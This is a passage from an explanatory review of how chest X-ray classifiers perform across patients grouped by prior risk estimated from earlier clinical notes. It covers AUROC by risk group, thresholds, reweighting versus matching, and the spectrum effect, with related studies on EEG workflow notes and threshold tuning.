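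Wang and colleagues exclude the current stay, so all X-rays from one stay have the same pre-test probability for a given finding. If a patient's first X-ray shows a large effusion on Monday, the doctors expect to see it again on Tuesday, but the estimate is the same as it was before Monday's scan.

Everyone in the team's dataset had been in the hospital before, so the lowest-risk quarter is not a sample of healthy people. It might include a patient with kidney failure whose summaries give no reason to expect a fracture. The team left out new patients, but they could form a separate stratum, since a doctor would know their history was missing.

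The text classifiers also learn from the same automatic labels that Wang and colleagues later use to evaluate the image model. The labeler can make the same kinds of mistakes in the training and test sets, even when the sets contain different patients. Radiologists knew some of each patient's history when they wrote the reports, so a text classifier may also learn partly how they describe patients with a certain history. A classifier may therefore be well calibrated against these labels but not against actual disease.

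Such errors could make an image model look worse in one risk group than in another. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.90 in every group, but a tenth of the negatives in the highest-risk quarter actually have the finding because the labeler counted a hedged report as negative. If those patients' scores resemble those of other patients with the finding, the model will rank them correctly only half the time. The measured AUROC in that group would be

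0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86,

even though the model reads the images equally well in all groups. Hand-labeling a sample of X-rays from each quarter would show whether this is happening.

### Comparison with a clinician's suspicion

Wang and colleagues describe their estimate as a proxy for what clinicians know, but they did not compare it with clinicians' own estimates, which can be far from the true probabilities. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training. For a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and worsening shortness of breath, their median estimate of the probability of pneumonia was 80%, while the research evidence suggested 25% to 42%. After a negative X-ray, the median was still 50%, compared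 with 10% to 19% based on the evidence, and 73% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics.

*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports similar results from interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul, whose estimates were too high in all six scenarios.

Overestimation by doctors would not by itself invalidate the risk groups, which depend only on the order of the patients. If doctors doubled every probability, the same patients would still be in the top quarter. A difference between the doctors' ranking and the classifier's would matter more, but the survey by Morgan and colleagues did not test for one. Such a difference seems likely for pneumonia, because the symptoms in the survey's scenario were all new and earlier discharge summaries would mention the smoking at most. The classifier's estimate is probably closer to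 a doctor's suspicion for conditions such as metastatic cancer or heart failure, where the history is a large part of the reason to expect the finding.

A more direct test would be to show doctors each patient's history and current complaint, ask them to estimate the risk before they see the X-ray, and compare their ranking of the patients with the classifier's.

### Notes made while reading a recording

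Saab, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, used a different kind of note to evaluate a model that detects seizures in EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. At Stanford's adult and children's hospitals, technicians and other staff mark events on each EEG before a specialist makes the final diagnosis. These workflow notes are short and often use abbreviations, such as "sz" for seizure and "mvt" for movement. Two EEG readers identified 26 types of event in the 1,000 most common descriptions. The team then wrote search patterns to find each type and its synonyms.

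The two readers labeled the 37,588 one-minute test clips themselves, so mistakes in the workflow notes did not carry over into the test labels. This is an advantage over Wang and colleagues' design. The detector had an overall AUROC of 0.856, but Saab and colleagues found that it was higher for adults (0.894) than for children (0.829). Among adults, it was similar in intensive care (0.885) and elsewhere (0.894).

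The notes also showed which patterns the detector mistook for seizures. Its false-positive rate was 8% overall, but 27% on clips that technicians had wrongly marked as seizures. Saab and colleagues attribute this to training the detector on the technicians' labels. When they trained a new model to recognize all 26 types of event, the overall AUROC rose to 0.915 and the gap between adults and children shrank from 0.065 to 0.015.

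Staff write most of these notes while looking at the recording, so the notes are not clinical context. A group of clips with movement artifacts helps a developer see what confuses the model, but a doctor can't use it to decide in advance whether to trust the model for a particular patient. The patient's age and place of care are known beforehand, but Saab and colleagues took these from hospital data, not the workflow notes.

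### Extracting history with language models

Newer language models could replace both the phrase search and the averaged embeddings. A researcher could ask a model whether a patient has had a pneumothorax, when it happened and whether doctors treated it. The answers would be easier to check than an embedding, and they could distinguish an illness the patient had from one mentioned only in a denial. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B extracted eight variables from stroke procedure reports with 94.8% accuracy. The reference answers came from hospital staff without clinical training, and experts judged the model more accurate than the staff on seven of the eight. Procedure reports are probably an easier source than years of discharge summaries, which can contain copied text and contradictory diagnoses.

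Hospitals may also be able to estimate this risk without sending patients' records elsewhere. *Automated Chest CT Protocol Selection via Large Language Model Derived Text Embeddings* (2026) adapted an open-weight model on a hospital's own computers and used it to choose CT protocols from the text of imaging requests. The same kind of system could group patients in a test set by the reason for their scan.

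Language models can make a tentative diagnosis sound certain. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 annotated statements of uncertainty. When the models summarized or revised the text with an ordinary prompt, they preserved the original level of uncertainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the statements they kept into definite claims. If a summary changed "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a patient could end up in the wrong stratum.

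Asking a model to classify the uncertainty directly may work better. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash made broad distinctions reliably but often confused "probable" with "possible". Researchers could therefore put those two in one category, separate from confirmed and ruled-out diagnoses.

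## How chest X-ray models perform as prior risk rises

Wang and colleagues sorted patients into three groups by prior risk and compared an image model's accuracy across them. For most findings, the model was worse at distinguishing patients with the finding from those without it when prior risk was high. But when they applied one threshold to everyone, the model detected a larger share of the cases among high-risk patients. These results are compatible because the share of cases detected doesn't depend on how the model scores patients without the finding.

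### AUROC in the three risk groups

Wang and colleagues' main model was a DenseNet121, a common type of image-classification network. They followed the training method of an earlier model, CheXclusion, but their model's overall AUROCs were 0.01 to 0.05 lower, perhaps partly because every patient in their test set had been in the hospital before.

The table gives the model's AUROC in each group. Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or cells, and the cardiomediastinum is the central part of the chest, containing the heart and large vessels. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the lowest- and highest-risk quarters.

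| Finding | Lowest-risk quarter | Middle half | Highest-risk quarter | Change from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.738 | −0.093* |
| Edema | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.812 | −0.088* |
| Lung opacity | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.692 | −0.084* |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.728 | −0.081* |
| Pleural other | 0.837 | 0.798 | 0.759 | −0.078 |
| Consolidation | 0.854 | 0.800 | 0.778 | −0.076* |
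| Pleural effusion | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.876 | −0.066* |
| Support devices | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.858 | −0.060* |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.658 | −0.048 |
| Lung lesion | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.695 | −0.038 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.842 | −0.020 |
| Pneumonia | 0.708 | 0.697 | 0.693 | −0.015 |
| Fracture | 0.628 | 0.681 | 0.660 | +0.032 |

The AUROC was lower in the highest-risk quarter for 12 of the 13 findings, and significantly lower for seven. For pleural effusion, the share of pairs that the model put in the wrong order more than doubled, from 5.8% to 12.4%, though the AUROC was still 0.876. For edema, that share rose from 10.0% to 18.8%.

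The exceptions are hard to interpret. For fracture, the confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.545 to 0.709 in the lowest-risk quarter and 0.616 to 0.703 in the highest), so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. The AUROC for pneumonia barely changed, but the three pneumonia risk groups probably differ little in actual risk.

The overall pattern did not depend on the choice of text classifier. When the team grouped patients using classifiers based on word counts, AUROC fell significantly for the same seven findings, including edema, where it dropped from 0.908 to 0.826. Four findings had a higher AUROC in the highest-risk quarter, but not significantly. A second image network, ResNet50, was less accurate overall, but its AUROC was also lower in the highest-risk quarter for all 12 findings in the published table, significantly for six. All these checks used the same hospital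 and the same automatic labels, so they are not independent replications.

### Patients with and without a prior mention

The simpler split by prior mention shows the same pattern. AUROC was higher for patients without a prior mention for all 13 findings, significantly so for three: atelectasis (0.831 vs. 0.757), lung opacity (0.768 vs. 0.724) and cardiomegaly (0.819 vs. 0.787). This consistency across findings is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 13 comparisons are not independent because they involve the same patients.

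Most of the gaps between patients with and without a prior mention are smaller than those between the lowest and highest risk quarters. For edema, the AUROC was 0.900 without a prior mention and 0.889 with one. This split has no middle group between the extremes, and the prior-mention group for edema includes almost all patients, many of whom probably had low risk.

### Global and local thresholds

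Wang and colleagues compared the global threshold, which gives 95% specificity across all patients, with local thresholds, each set to give 95% specificity within one risk group. The choice of threshold matters for the edema results.

| Edema | Lowest-risk quarter | Middle half | Highest-risk quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, local thresholds | 0.595 | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| Specificity, local thresholds | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
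| Sensitivity, global threshold | 0.246 | 0.391 | 0.521 |
| Specificity, global threshold | 0.991 | 0.961 | 0.871 |

With local thresholds, the model found twice the share of edema cases in the lowest-risk quarter as in the highest, but with the global threshold it found a larger share in the highest-risk quarter. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to higher scores among high-risk patients, which put more of them over the fixed threshold whether or not they had edema.

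The figures for the global threshold allow a rough estimate of this shift. If scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, the average score of patients without edema is 2.37 standard deviations below the threshold in the lowest-risk quarter and 1.13 below it in the highest. The average score of patients with edema goes from 0.69 below the threshold to 0.05 above it. The average therefore rises by about 1.24 standard deviations for patients without edema, but only about 0.74 for patients with it.

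Sensitivity at the global threshold rises because patients with edema score higher. The AUROC falls because scores rise even more for patients without edema, which narrows the gap between the two groups' averages from 1.68 to 1.18. These gaps imply AUROCs of about 0.88 and 0.80, close to the measured 0.900 and 0.812, so the approximation seems reasonable. It doesn't explain why the scores shift. The cause could be visible disease or traces of the patient's history that the model picks up.

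The pattern was similar for the other findings at the global threshold. Sensitivity was higher in the highest-risk quarter than in the lowest for all 13, significantly for eight, and specificity was significantly lower for all 13. In an extreme case, cardiomegaly, the model flagged 40.3% of the high-risk patients who had it but only 4.7% of the low-risk patients who had it. A local threshold would have raised the low-risk figure to 29.3%.

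With local thresholds, sensitivity was significantly lower in the highest-risk quarter for five findings: atelectasis, edema, lung opacity, pleural effusion and support devices. It was slightly higher for lung lesion and pneumothorax. AUROC covers every threshold, so it may not follow the same trend as sensitivity at one specificity.

The choice of threshold also affects the comparison by prior mention. For pleural effusion, sensitivity was higher with a prior mention than without one at the global threshold (0.629 against 0.525), but lower at local thresholds (0.588 against 0.623). In Wang and colleagues' table, sensitivity at local thresholds was higher without a prior mention for all findings except two, although they describe it as consistently higher. For lung lesion it was lower (0.206 against 0.253), and for pneumonia it was 0.195 in both groups.

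### Predictive values for edema

Predictive values also depend on how common edema is in each group. Wang and colleagues do not report this, so the following calculation assumes a prevalence of 3% in the lowest-risk quarter and 30% in the highest, which is compatible with the overall prevalence of 11%. The counts are for 1,000 patients in each group.

| Risk group and threshold | Edema found | Edema missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
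|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk, global | 7 | 23 | 9 | 46% | 98% |
| Highest risk, global | 156 | 144 | 90 | 63% | 81% |
| Lowest risk, local | 18 | 12 | 49 | 27% | 99% |
| Highest risk, local | 90 | 210 | 35 | 72% | 76% |

At the global threshold, a flag is more likely to be right for a high-risk patient than for a low-risk one (63% against 46%), mainly because edema is much more common in the high-risk group. This holds even though the model has a lower AUROC and produces ten times as many false alarms in that group. But a flag is more informative for a low-risk patient, because it raises the probability of edema from 3% to 46%, compared with an increase from 30% to 63% for a high-risk patient.

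The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, measures this directly. It is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of the finding. For edema, it is about 27 in the lowest-risk quarter and 4 in the highest. The low-risk figures are uncertain because they depend on a very small false-positive rate. Within the confidence interval for specificity alone (0.987 to 0.995), the positive predictive value in the lowest-risk quarter could range from about 37% to 60%.

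The absence of a flag is less informative in both groups. It lowers the probability of edema from 3% to 2.3% in low-risk patients and from 30% to 19% in high-risk patients. A doctor who already suspects edema therefore can't use an unflagged X-ray to rule it out.

Using the pooled accuracy for everyone would give misleading predictive values. Across the whole test set, the model's sensitivity for edema is about 46% at 95% specificity. Applying that sensitivity and specificity to both groups gives positive predictive values of 22% for low-risk patients and 80% for high-risk patients. Compared with the values in the table, these greatly understate how reliable a flag is for low-risk patients and overstate it for high-risk patients.

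Wang and colleagues warn that a global threshold can suppress the model's performance in low-risk patients, where it discriminates best. Local thresholds with equal specificity fix this, but they also raise the threshold for the patients who most often have edema. Across the 2,000 patients in the example, they reduce false alarms from 99 to 84 but increase missed cases from 166 to 222. A hospital could instead lower the threshold only for low-risk patients, which would find about 10 more cases per 1,000 but also raise about 40 more false alarms.

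### Calibration and the Brier skill score

In principle, a single threshold would be best if every score were an accurate probability in both groups and if the harm from each type of error, a missed case or a false alarm, were the same for every patient. Different thresholds make sense if those harms differ between groups or if the scores are poorly calibrated in one of them.

The adaptive calibration error was largest in the highest-risk quarter for all 13 findings. For edema, it was 0.024 in the lowest-risk quarter and 0.065 in the highest. But the low-risk error may be worse relative to prevalence. If 3% of low-risk patients and 30% of high-risk patients had edema, the average gaps of 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points would be about four-fifths and one-fifth of prevalence, respectively.

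The Brier skill score was higher in the highest-risk quarter than in the lowest for nine findings, but the confidence intervals were clearly separated for only three of them.

| Finding | Brier skill score, lowest-risk quarter | Brier skill score, highest-risk quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.085 | 0.187 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.293 | 0.405 |
| Pneumothorax | −0.026 | 0.149 |

The likely reason is that a rare finding leaves little room to improve on predicting the prevalence for every patient. If 3% of patients have edema, giving everyone a probability of 3% produces a very small average error. A model can rank these patients well and still gain little over that baseline, especially if its probabilities are slightly too high for the many patients without edema.

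Wang and colleagues define the baseline as the global prevalence but do not state whether they recalculated it for each risk group. If they used 11.2% for everyone, the edema skill scores measured against each group's own prevalence would be about −0.13 for the low-risk group and 0.05 for the high-risk group, assuming prevalences of 3% and 30%. Both are lower than the published values, but the high-risk group would still score higher.

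### The spectrum effect in older diagnostic tests

Researchers found similar differences in laboratory tests long before image classifiers existed. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), Lachs and colleagues studied a urine dipstick test for urinary tract infection in 366 adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the test, clinicians recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who did not know the clinical assessment ran the dipstick test and a urine culture, the reference standard.

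The dipstick detected 92% of infections (confidence interval 82% to 98%) in the 107 patients whose estimated probability of infection was above 50%, but only 56% in the other 259. The published confidence interval for the 56% figure is 3% to 79%, which is so lopsided that it may contain a misprint.

A dipstick has the same cut-off for everyone, so these results can be compared with the image model's at its global threshold. Sensitivity rose with prior risk in both cases. Lachs and colleagues had a more direct measure of prior risk, because clinicians estimated it from the patient's current symptoms rather than from old discharge summaries.

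A later study in Kenyan hospitals, *Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the urine dipstick test*, also shows the loss of specificity. The test had a sensitivity of 69.2% and a specificity of 60.4% in inpatients, compared with 62.7% and 73.9% in outpatients. The study grouped patients by where they received care, which is only a rough guide to their risk of infection.

The spectrum effect is a change in a test's accuracy caused by a different mix of mild, severe and easily confused cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. They prefer "effect" to the older term "spectrum bias" because the variation between patient groups is real and not just a study design error.

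They explain it with a simulation. Each person has a true value of some trait, such as blood sugar, and has the disease if that value is above a fixed limit. The test measures the trait with some error, so it is most often wrong about people close to the limit. If the whole population shifts toward higher values, more healthy people are just below the limit and more sick people are well above it, so specificity falls and sensitivity rises. As prevalence varied between roughly 2% and 50%, sensitivity and specificity changed by up to about 30 percentage points, and likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

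The edema results fit this simulation. From the lowest- to the highest-risk quarter, sensitivity at the global threshold rose, specificity fell and the positive likelihood ratio dropped from 27 to 4. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a similar contrast for an exercise test for coronary artery disease, whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. Under the assumed prevalences, the equivalent fall for edema is about 0.44 points, near the top of that range.

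The mix of patients affects sensitivity and specificity separately. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) note in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that sensitivity looks too high when a study's cases are sicker than those in practice, and specificity looks too high when its patients without the disease are unusually healthy. High-risk patients with edema may have more severe edema, which would be easier to detect and so raise sensitivity. Those without edema may have other heart or lung problems that look similar on an X-ray, which would cause more false positives and so lower specificity.

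The spectrum effect does not by itself predict a lower AUROC in high-risk patients. If scores had risen equally for patients with and without edema, sensitivity at the global threshold would have risen, specificity would have fallen and the AUROC would have stayed the same. Yes-or-no results alone can't distinguish that case from a real loss of discrimination, but Wang and colleagues analyzed continuous scores, which showed a real loss for most findings.

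### Setting thresholds for groups of patients

Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, tested separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients at a university hospital in Munich. They ran a pre-commercial AI system on 15,786 upright chest X-rays from 2018. A radiologist read a random sample of 200 from each group as a reference, so the results don't depend on automatic labels.

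| Pleural effusion | Outpatients | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the sample | 23.5% | 46.5% |
| Sensitivity, developer's threshold | 46.8% | 76.3% |
| Specificity, developer's threshold | 98.0% | 88.8% |
| Sensitivity, group's own threshold | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| Specificity, group's own threshold | 69.3% | 66.4% |

At the developer's threshold, sensitivity was higher and specificity lower in the group with more effusions, as Wang and colleagues also found. The pattern was less consistent for other findings. Specificity was lower in inpatients for all four findings in the study, but sensitivity for consolidation was similar in outpatients (53.2%) and inpatients (58.6%).

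In the Munich data, the model detected a larger share of effusions in inpatients than in outpatients at nearly the same specificity. At the developer's threshold, sensitivity in inpatients was 76.3% and specificity was 88.8%. When Rudolph and colleagues applied the inpatient threshold to outpatients, sensitivity was 63.8% and specificity was 88.2%. The local-threshold result for effusion in Boston was the opposite, with sensitivity falling from 0.651 in the lowest-risk quarter to 0.442 in the highest. The Munich difference could be chance, since the sample contained only 47 outpatients with an effusion. Inpatients may also have had larger effusions, and being an inpatient is not the same as having a history of effusion.

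Rudolph and colleagues lowered each group's threshold until another one-point gain in sensitivity would have raised the share of flagged X-rays by more than one point. This limit is very permissive, because at an outpatient prevalence of 23.5%, one extra point of sensitivity finds only about 0.24 more effusions per 100 X-rays. If it also adds one flag per 100 X-rays, about one in four of the additional flags is correct, which is no better than flagging X-rays at random. The team therefore treats its thresholds as an upper limit on how sensitive the system should be.

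Among the 200 outpatients in the sample, the new threshold found 19 more effusions but caused 44 more false alarms. Across all outpatients, the share of X-rays flagged rose from 10.6% to 44.0%. Raising the threshold for lung nodules in inpatients worked better. The share flagged fell from 38.7% to 22.0% while sensitivity stayed at 90.9%, although the sensitivity figure is based on only 11 patients with nodules. Three of the study's authors work for Siemens Healthineers, which also funded research at the department.

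Another option is to keep one threshold for everyone but choose it to protect the group that the model misses most often. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, tried this for rare findings. They used demographic groups based on sex, age, race and insurance, but the method could also work for groups based on clinical history.

They first set each finding's threshold to maximize the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value. For rare findings, they then chose a new threshold to maximize sensitivity in the worst-off group while keeping the positive predictive value at 5% or more. The model and its scores stayed the same, so the AUROC could not change.

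| Dataset and rule for rare findings | Share of cases missed | Flags per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, F1 score | 47.1% | 4.9 |
| VinDr-CXR, 5% minimum | 26.9% | 38.9 |
| VinDr-CXR, 10% minimum | 31.3% | 18.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR, F1 score | 86.6% | 6.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 5% minimum | 74.1% | 19.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 10% minimum | 81.1% | 7.1 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the 5% rule reduced the share of cases missed in the worst-off racial group from 94.5% to 88.0%, and in the worst-off insurance group from 90.2% to 81.9%. The model still missed most rare findings. The results for VinDr-CXR, a smaller dataset, look better but are much less certain, because its test set had only 56 positive labels for rare findings. About half of its images also had no usable record of the patient's sex, which probably explains why the miss rate for the worse-off sex (15.7%) was lower than the rate for all patients (26.9%).

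Lowering a shared threshold produces many false positives among high-risk patients when scores differ greatly between groups, as they do for edema. Under the bell-curve approximation, a shared threshold low enough to find about 60% of the edema cases in the lowest-risk quarter would also flag about a third of the high-risk patients without edema. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but the software would need to know each patient's risk group. Rudolph and colleagues note that manufacturers often don't let hospitals adjust thresholds, and that changes to approved products in Europe must comply with medical device rules.

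## Do models read disease or infer history? Matching and reweighting

Wang and colleagues' model gave high-risk patients higher scores even when they did not have the finding. The model may use traces of their history in the image as evidence of the finding, or people who have been ill before may have X-rays that look more abnormal. To measure how much the model's accuracy depends on the link between history and the finding, Wang and colleagues removed this link in two separate evaluations, one by matching patients and the other by weighting them.

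### Matching patients with the same prior risk

A matched evaluation pairs each X-ray that shows the finding with one that lacks it and has a nearly equal pre-test probability. Wang and colleagues chose the pairs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total difference in probability. For example, if two X-rays with the finding have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, and two without it have 0.10 and 0.36, pairing 0.30 with the nearest value, 0.36, would leave 0.40 with 0.10, for a total difference of 0.36. The algorithm instead pairs 0.30 with 0.10 and 0.40 with 0.36, for a total of 0.24.

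The matched set excludes negatives without a partner. About 11% of the 20,770 test images are positive for edema, so the matched set for edema should have roughly 4,600 images. The team then computed an ordinary AUROC on this set, comparing each positive with every negative, not only its partner.

### Reweighting the test set

A reweighted evaluation keeps every patient but counts some more than others. A patient with label y and clinical context c gets the weight

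w = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | C = c),

which is the overall frequency of the label divided by its frequency among patients with that context. Patients whose label is surprising given their history count for more.

The weights must make context and label independent without changing the distribution of images among patients with a given label and context. Independence requires the joint probability of label and context to be P(Y) × P(C). In the original population it is P(Y | C) × P(C), so dividing the required probability by the original one gives w = P(Y) / P(Y | C). For the AUROC, each positive-negative pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights.

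Two patients whose notes Wang and colleagues excerpt illustrate the weighting. About 23% of all images are positive for pleural effusion. One patient had an earlier admission for a massive effusion, a pre-test probability of 0.9237 and an effusion on the new X-ray, so the weight is 0.23 / 0.9237, or about 0.25. The other had a pre-test probability of 0.0003 and no effusion, so the weight is 0.77 / 0.9997, or about 0.77. If the second patient had had an effusion, the weight would have been 0.23 / 0.0003, or about 767.

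A few very large weights like this could dominate the result, and they depend on how accurate the smallest probabilities are. They don't seem to have caused much of a problem here. For pneumothorax, the confidence interval is 0.031 wide with reweighting and 0.024 without it.

### One set of scores, three AUROCs

In the earlier example, 5% of 1,000 low-risk patients and 40% of 1,000 high-risk patients have the finding, so the overall prevalence is 22.5%. Reweighting gives each low-risk positive a weight of 0.225 / 0.05 = 4.5 and each high-risk positive a weight of 0.225 / 0.40 ≈ 0.56. The 50 low-risk positives and the 400 high-risk positives then each count as 225 patients in total. Matching instead keeps all 450 positives at their original weight and selects 50 low-risk and 400 high-risk negatives.

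| Positive from | Negative from | AUROC | Share of pairs, standard | Share of pairs, reweighted | Share of pairs, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Low risk | 0.95 | 54.5% | 25% | 9.9% |
| High risk | High risk | 0.75 | 34.4% | 25% | 79.0% |
| Low risk | Low risk | 0.90 | 6.8% | 25% | 1.2% |
| Low risk | High risk | 0.62 | 4.3% | 25% | 9.9% |
| All | All | | 0.864 | 0.805 | 0.759 |

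The last row gives the overall AUROC for each method. All three columns use the same model and scores, and only the mix of pairs changes. Reweighting keeps the original balance of low- and high-risk patients. Matching gives the negatives the same histories as the positives, so 89% of the matched patients in this example are high-risk. The matched AUROC is therefore close to the AUROC within the high-risk stratum.

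The matched AUROC is also slightly lower than the covariate-adjusted AUROC of 0.767, because score differences between strata only add noise after matching. Janes and Pepe warned of this loss in matched studies.

### Results for chest X-rays

The table shows the three AUROCs for eight of the 13 findings. The last column gives the model's lowest AUROC among the three risk groups.

| Finding | Standard | Reweighted | Matched | Lowest of the three risk groups |
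|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| Edema | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.749 | 0.812 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 | 0.842 |
| Consolidation | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.641 | 0.778 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.811 | 0.751 | 0.666 | 0.728 |
| Lung lesion | 0.756 | 0.720 | 0.598 | 0.695 |
| Pneumonia | 0.707 | 0.692 | 0.624 | 0.693 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.589 | 0.658 |

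Across all 13 findings, reweighting lowered AUROC by an average of 0.027 and matching lowered it by 0.121. Reweighting removed about 9% of the model's apparent skill, measured as AUROC above 0.5, and matching removed about 40%. The matched confidence interval lies entirely below the standard one for every finding, while the reweighted interval does so for only six, including cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion.

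Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second network, ResNet50, but the published table of those results contains an error. Its column of standard AUROCs is a copy of the column for the main network, DenseNet121. For pneumothorax, the table therefore shows a fall from 0.879 to 0.764 with reweighting. ResNet50's standard AUROC was actually 0.782, as the team reports elsewhere. Correcting the starting values reduces the average drop from reweighting from 0.100 to 0.025, which is almost the same as for DenseNet121.

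### Why matching lowers AUROC so much more

The two methods evaluate different mixes of patients, which explains some of the gap between their results, but probably not most of it. For all 13 findings, the matched AUROC is lower than the AUROC in any of the three risk groups. For pneumothorax, it is 0.722, while the model reached at least 0.842 in every group. Noise from comparing patients in different groups can push a matched AUROC below that of every group, but the shift in scores between groups is too small to have such a large effect here. With the bell-curve approximation used earlier for edema, the published sensitivities and specificities give an expected AUROC of about 0.85 for pneumothorax under both methods, close to the reweighted result of 0.857.

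The pneumonia results are another reason for doubt. Earlier notes hardly predict pneumonia (AUROC 0.592), so removing their link to the label should have little effect on the model's AUROC. Reweighting lowered it by only 0.015, but matching lowered it by 0.083.

One possible cause is that the algorithm paired X-rays of the same patient. X-rays from one hospital stay have identical pre-test probabilities, so an algorithm that minimizes differences will favor these pairs unless a rule prevents it. A patient might have a pneumothorax on Monday and another X-ray on Wednesday whose report mentions only the position of a tube. Wang and colleagues count a blank label as negative, so Wednesday's X-ray could be matched with Monday's as a negative even if some air is still there. Many such pairs would make the matched set unusually hard to classify, for reasons that have little to do with clinical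 history.

This explanation is an inference from the study's design. Allowing matches only between different patients would test it. Until someone does this, the reweighted AUROC is the better guide to how much the model depends on the history in earlier notes. It may still understate the role of clinical context as a whole, because those notes leave out the current stay and the reason for the scan.

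### Calibration after matching

One-to-one matching makes half of the test images positive, whatever the real prevalence. This distorts calibration even if nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose 11% of patients have edema and a well-calibrated model gives someone a score of 0.11, meaning that the image did not change the odds. In the matched set, about half of the patients with that score will have edema, so the score will look far too low.

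The published calibration error for edema rises from 0.012 in the standard test to 0.178 in the matched test, but only to 0.025 with reweighting, which preserves prevalence. The Brier skill score falls from 0.359 to −0.049 with matching, mostly because matching changes the prevalence.

These calibration figures come from tables that conflict with the results by risk group. In those tables, the overall sensitivity for cardiomegaly at 95% specificity is 0.638, but the sensitivities in the three risk groups are 0.047, 0.193 and 0.403, and an average of these cannot exceed 0.403. For pneumothorax, the overall sensitivity is 0.213, lower than in any of the groups. The two sets of tables can't describe the same predictions, so the calibration figures are useful only as an illustration. The standard AUROCs agree with the model's overall results, so the problem does not seem to affect them.

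### The shortcut argument

The argument that models use history as a shortcut assumes that history predicts the label, which it does for most findings, though barely for pneumonia. It also assumes that an X-ray contains traces of the patient's history, which is plausible because a pacemaker or an old surgical clip is plainly visible. If the model uses such traces to raise its scores, its AUROC will be lower in a population where history does not predict the label, which is what Wang and colleagues found.

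But the drop doesn't prove that the model used those traces, because a model that doesn't use them could show the same drop. Suppose a model for edema measures only how hazy the lungs look, which doctors also associate with edema. People with chronic heart or lung disease may have slightly hazy lungs even when they have no edema, so the model gives them higher scores. This model uses no shortcut, but its four AUROCs could still be exactly those in the two-stratum example, and reweighting would lower its overall AUROC from 0.864 to 0.805. A second model that ignores haze in high-risk patients and adds points for a pacemaker might give the same numbers.

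The drop does show that scores depend on context among patients with the same label. If history made no difference to the distribution of scores among patients with edema or among patients without it, the four AUROCs would be equal and changing the mix of pairs would have no effect.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, reaches the same point from a more general theory. Case-mix is the mix of patients a model encounters. In most diagnosis, the disease causes the signs a model uses to predict it. If the case-mix then changes only in how common the disease is, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, while calibration changes. In one of his simulations, a single measurement averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in sick people, with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is about 0.76 whether 20%, 33% or 50% of people are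 sick.

The rule fails when something else influences both the signs and the disease. Van Amsterdam's example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, which works because smoking causes both. If the number of smokers changes, AUROC and calibration may change too. Chest X-rays are partly like this, because heart failure makes edema more likely and also changes how the heart and lungs look on days without edema.

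He also checked the theory against published evaluations of cardiovascular models and found that AUROC varied more for models that predict future events, as expected. But only 16 of the 1,170 evaluations were of diagnostic models, so the data provide little evidence about diagnosis.

### Earlier evidence for shortcuts

Some earlier studies better separated the effect of shortcuts from the effect of patients looking sicker. In the artificial datasets described above, AUROC rose when pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. Zech and colleagues also reversed the rates, with 9.9% at the NIH and 0.1% at Mount Sinai, and AUROC was still higher than with equal rates (0.849 against 0.739). The networks apparently learned to give higher scores to images from whichever hospital had more pneumonia in the training data. If Mount Sinai's patients had scored higher only because they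 looked sicker, reversing the rates should have hurt the model's performance.

The team divided each X-ray into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an image as coming from NIH with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were especially informative.

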